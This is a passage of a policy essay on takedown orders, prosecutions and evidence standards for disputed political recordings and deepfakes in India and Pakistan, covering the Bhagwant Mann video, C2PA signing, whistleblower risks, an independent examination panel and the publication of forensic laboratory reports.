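The case of a video that seemed to show Bhagwant Mann sprinkling alcohol on pictures of the Sikh Gurus shows what can go wrong. Punjab's police, who answer to Mann's government, found the video on 21 October 2025, and a magistrate in Mohali ordered it removed the next day. According to *India* (2025), an analysis by the French law firm DDG, the magistrate treated the content as fabricated but held that nobody had to prove at the emergency stage that AI had made it. Lokmat Times' *Punjab court directs social media platforms to remove videos targeting CM Mann* (2025) reported that an order on 24 October listed 166 links and gave the platforms 24 hours to comply.

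AAP then treated the emergency order as a verdict, although the court had ordered the video removed everywhere without having it tested. According to The Tribune, AAP spokesman Baltej Pannu said that the court had "categorically declared" the video fake, and the party continued to cite the removal as proof. Eight months later, the Akal Takht announced that two laboratories had found the video authentic. NDTV similarly presented the Atishi order as a verdict, reporting it under the words "Jalandhar Court Clears Atishi".

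The magistrate got one thing right by ordering Meta to preserve the files, account data and logs, so that investigators could still examine what the public could no longer see.

Courts also remove recordings that nobody calls fake. In 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered the journalist Rajdeep Sardesai to take down a video of the BJP spokesperson Shazia Ilmi. Newslaundry's *‘No authority to record’* (2024) reports that the judge had watched the unedited footage and objected that the camera kept recording after Ilmi had left the programme. Privacy is a reasonable concern, but the same objection would apply to almost every leaked call.

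#### Orders that few people see

Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, before the three-hour rule, according to *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026). That was nearly three times as many as a year earlier. The figure covers much more than fakes, and many of the restrictions may have been justified.

Singh also describes the case of Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist who found out only through X that police in two districts of Uttar Pradesh wanted his posts removed. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said that inspectors had sent both notices and that senior officers told him they knew nothing about them. An inspector is several ranks below the minimum that MeitY describes, so if Gupta is right, the safeguard failed both times.

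Opposition parties have lost whole accounts, including the Facebook and Instagram pages of AAP's Gujarat branch. According to *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages* (Bakshi, 2026), India's Supreme Court told Meta in August 2026 to restore the pages on condition that objectionable posts were removed. If removing some posts was enough, blocking the pages was excessive.

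#### Prosecutions

In March 2025, two months after Pakistan amended PECA, the FIA arrested Farhan Mallick, a journalist who founded the online channel Raftar. The case against him included the new false-information offence, section 26A, and an accusation that the channel carried "anti-state" content. A court released him on bail in April. In January 2026 an Islamabad court convicted two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, over social media posts, partly under the same section. Neither case was about a disputed recording, but both show whom the authorities chose to pursue with a law the government had presented as a remedy for fake news.

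India has prosecuted people for sharing recordings. When Khaira won the order against Meta in August, he was facing a police case in Punjab over the Atishi clip. The same laws can protect or threaten an opposition politician at different times, depending partly on who controls the police.

Ordinary users can also be accused. In November 2025, police in Bengaluru opened a case against an Instagram user over an AI video, styled as a news broadcast, that showed Karnataka's deputy chief minister pushing the chief minister, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Indian Politicians, FIR Filed*. Some viewers may have believed the video, but a label would probably have dealt with that. A criminal case over a quarrel between the state's two most powerful men will make other users nervous about posting anything on the subject, even if it is true.

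### Signed recordings

One proposed alternative is to prove which recordings are real instead of hunting for fakes. The best-known method is C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or editing program writes a record of how and when it made the file.
2. It computes a hash of the picture or sound and puts that in the record.
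3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate connects the key to a manufacturer or publisher.
4. Anyone can later check the signature and compute the hash again. If somebody has changed the file or the record, the check fails.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the microphone picked up a real conversation. A forger could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker, record it, and get a valid signature. Devices also have bugs. Nikon withdrew its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't taken.

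The method suits official footage. The Delhi Assembly or a chief minister's office could sign its recordings. Both want people to know where their footage comes from and can publish their keys in advance. If someone put a cloned voice over a rally speech, a fact-checker could find the signed original and compare the two in minutes. A signature wouldn't have settled which word Atishi said, however. The gain is also modest because fact-checkers already find most of these originals.

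A leaked call can be genuine and still have no digital signature. Nobody signs an illegal tap, and a leaker who plays a call through a loudspeaker and re-records it to hide its source loses any signature on the original. Many platforms also strip signatures from uploaded files. If voters learn to expect signatures, a minister can dismiss a genuine leak because it lacks one.

#### The danger to whistleblowers

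A signed record can contain the time, the place and the model of phone. C2PA doesn't require a name, and Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key for every photograph so that nobody can link two pictures to one phone. But if five people attended a meeting and only one owns that model, the police can still work out who made the recording.

India's labelling rule could also expose leakers who disguise their voices with AI. The source of the Manipur tapes reportedly cut his own voice out of the recording for safety, which weakened it as evidence. Disguising his voice with AI would have kept the conversation whole. But under the 2026 rules, the disguised file should carry a permanent identifier for the service he used, and the police could ask that service for his account details. The rules also require platforms to warn users that the platform may disclose an offender's identity to the victim, who in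 this case might be the chief minister.

A simpler precaution would help more. A source could compute the hash of the full recording on the day it was made and leave it with a lawyer, or publish it without explanation. The hash reveals nothing useful about the conversation or the source. Years later, it would prove that the full recording existed that day and had not been altered since. It wouldn't rule out a fake made before that day, but the Supreme Court could have used such a hash to answer some of its questions about the Manipur recordings.

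### A panel that answers within a day

Independent examiners could give platforms and voters a quick opinion on whether a recording is fake, so that the police don't have to. WITNESS's rapid response scheme and India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit already do something similar for journalists and the public. India's government is also paying for detection tools, including one that detects cloned voices in real time, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). A panel of independent examiners could use those tools without answering to the ministry.

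The parties would have to agree on the panel's members before an election, when nobody knows whose recording will leak first. Some members should come from abroad, since local examiners can lose contracts or face worse retaliation. The panel would publish one of three answers (fake, probably genuine, can't tell) and its reasons.

It would need a rule for when to recommend removal. Let p be the probability that a clip is fake, L the harm of leaving a fake online and R the harm of removing a genuine clip. Removal does more good than harm only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × R, or:

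p > R / (R + L)

If suppressing a true leak is as harmful as leaving a fake up, the panel should be more than 50 per cent sure that a recording is fake before suppressing it. If suppressing a true leak is twice as harmful, the panel should be more than 67 per cent sure. A detector's flag that raises the probability of a fake from 5 to 32 per cent is not enough in either case, while finding the original footage of a doctored speech is easily enough in both.

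The panel would often answer "can't tell" about recordings of private calls, and a guilty politician would quote that as if it meant "fake". I would still prefer that answer to an inspector's guess. Platforms could add a note that the recording is disputed and limit mass forwarding for a day or two. Both steps are easy to reverse and keep the evidence available. None of this would affect copies in WhatsApp's private chats, which the company can't read.

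### Publishing laboratory reports

The simplest reform would be to require anyone who announces a forensic result, including ministers, police forces, parties and religious bodies, to publish the report. The published report should name the laboratory and the client, and give the file's hash, the exact question the laboratory was asked and the method's error rate.

A publication requirement would have changed the dispute over the Mann video, though it wouldn't make a biased examiner honest. The Punjab government announced findings from two laboratories that its ministers wouldn't name, and the police in Haryana later said that neither existed. If the ministers had been required to name them, reporters could have checked the same day whether they existed. A real laboratory could also disown a report forged in its name. The Akal Takht would have had to publish its two reports too, and readers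 could have seen whether either tried to identify the man.

Some exceptions are justified. A report on a sexual deepfake may describe images the victim wants kept private, and one on a secret recording may reveal who made it. Police may also need to withhold some findings until trial. In those cases a judge could approve a shorter version that still names the laboratory and gives the hash, the question examined and the answer. Forgers can also learn from detailed reports what examiners look for, though they can already learn a good deal by running their fakes through free detectors.

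The duty should begin when somebody orders a test, so that clients can't hide unwelcome results. A public register would need to list only the date, the client, the laboratory and the file's hash for each test. If no result appeared after three months, journalists could see from the register whom to ask.
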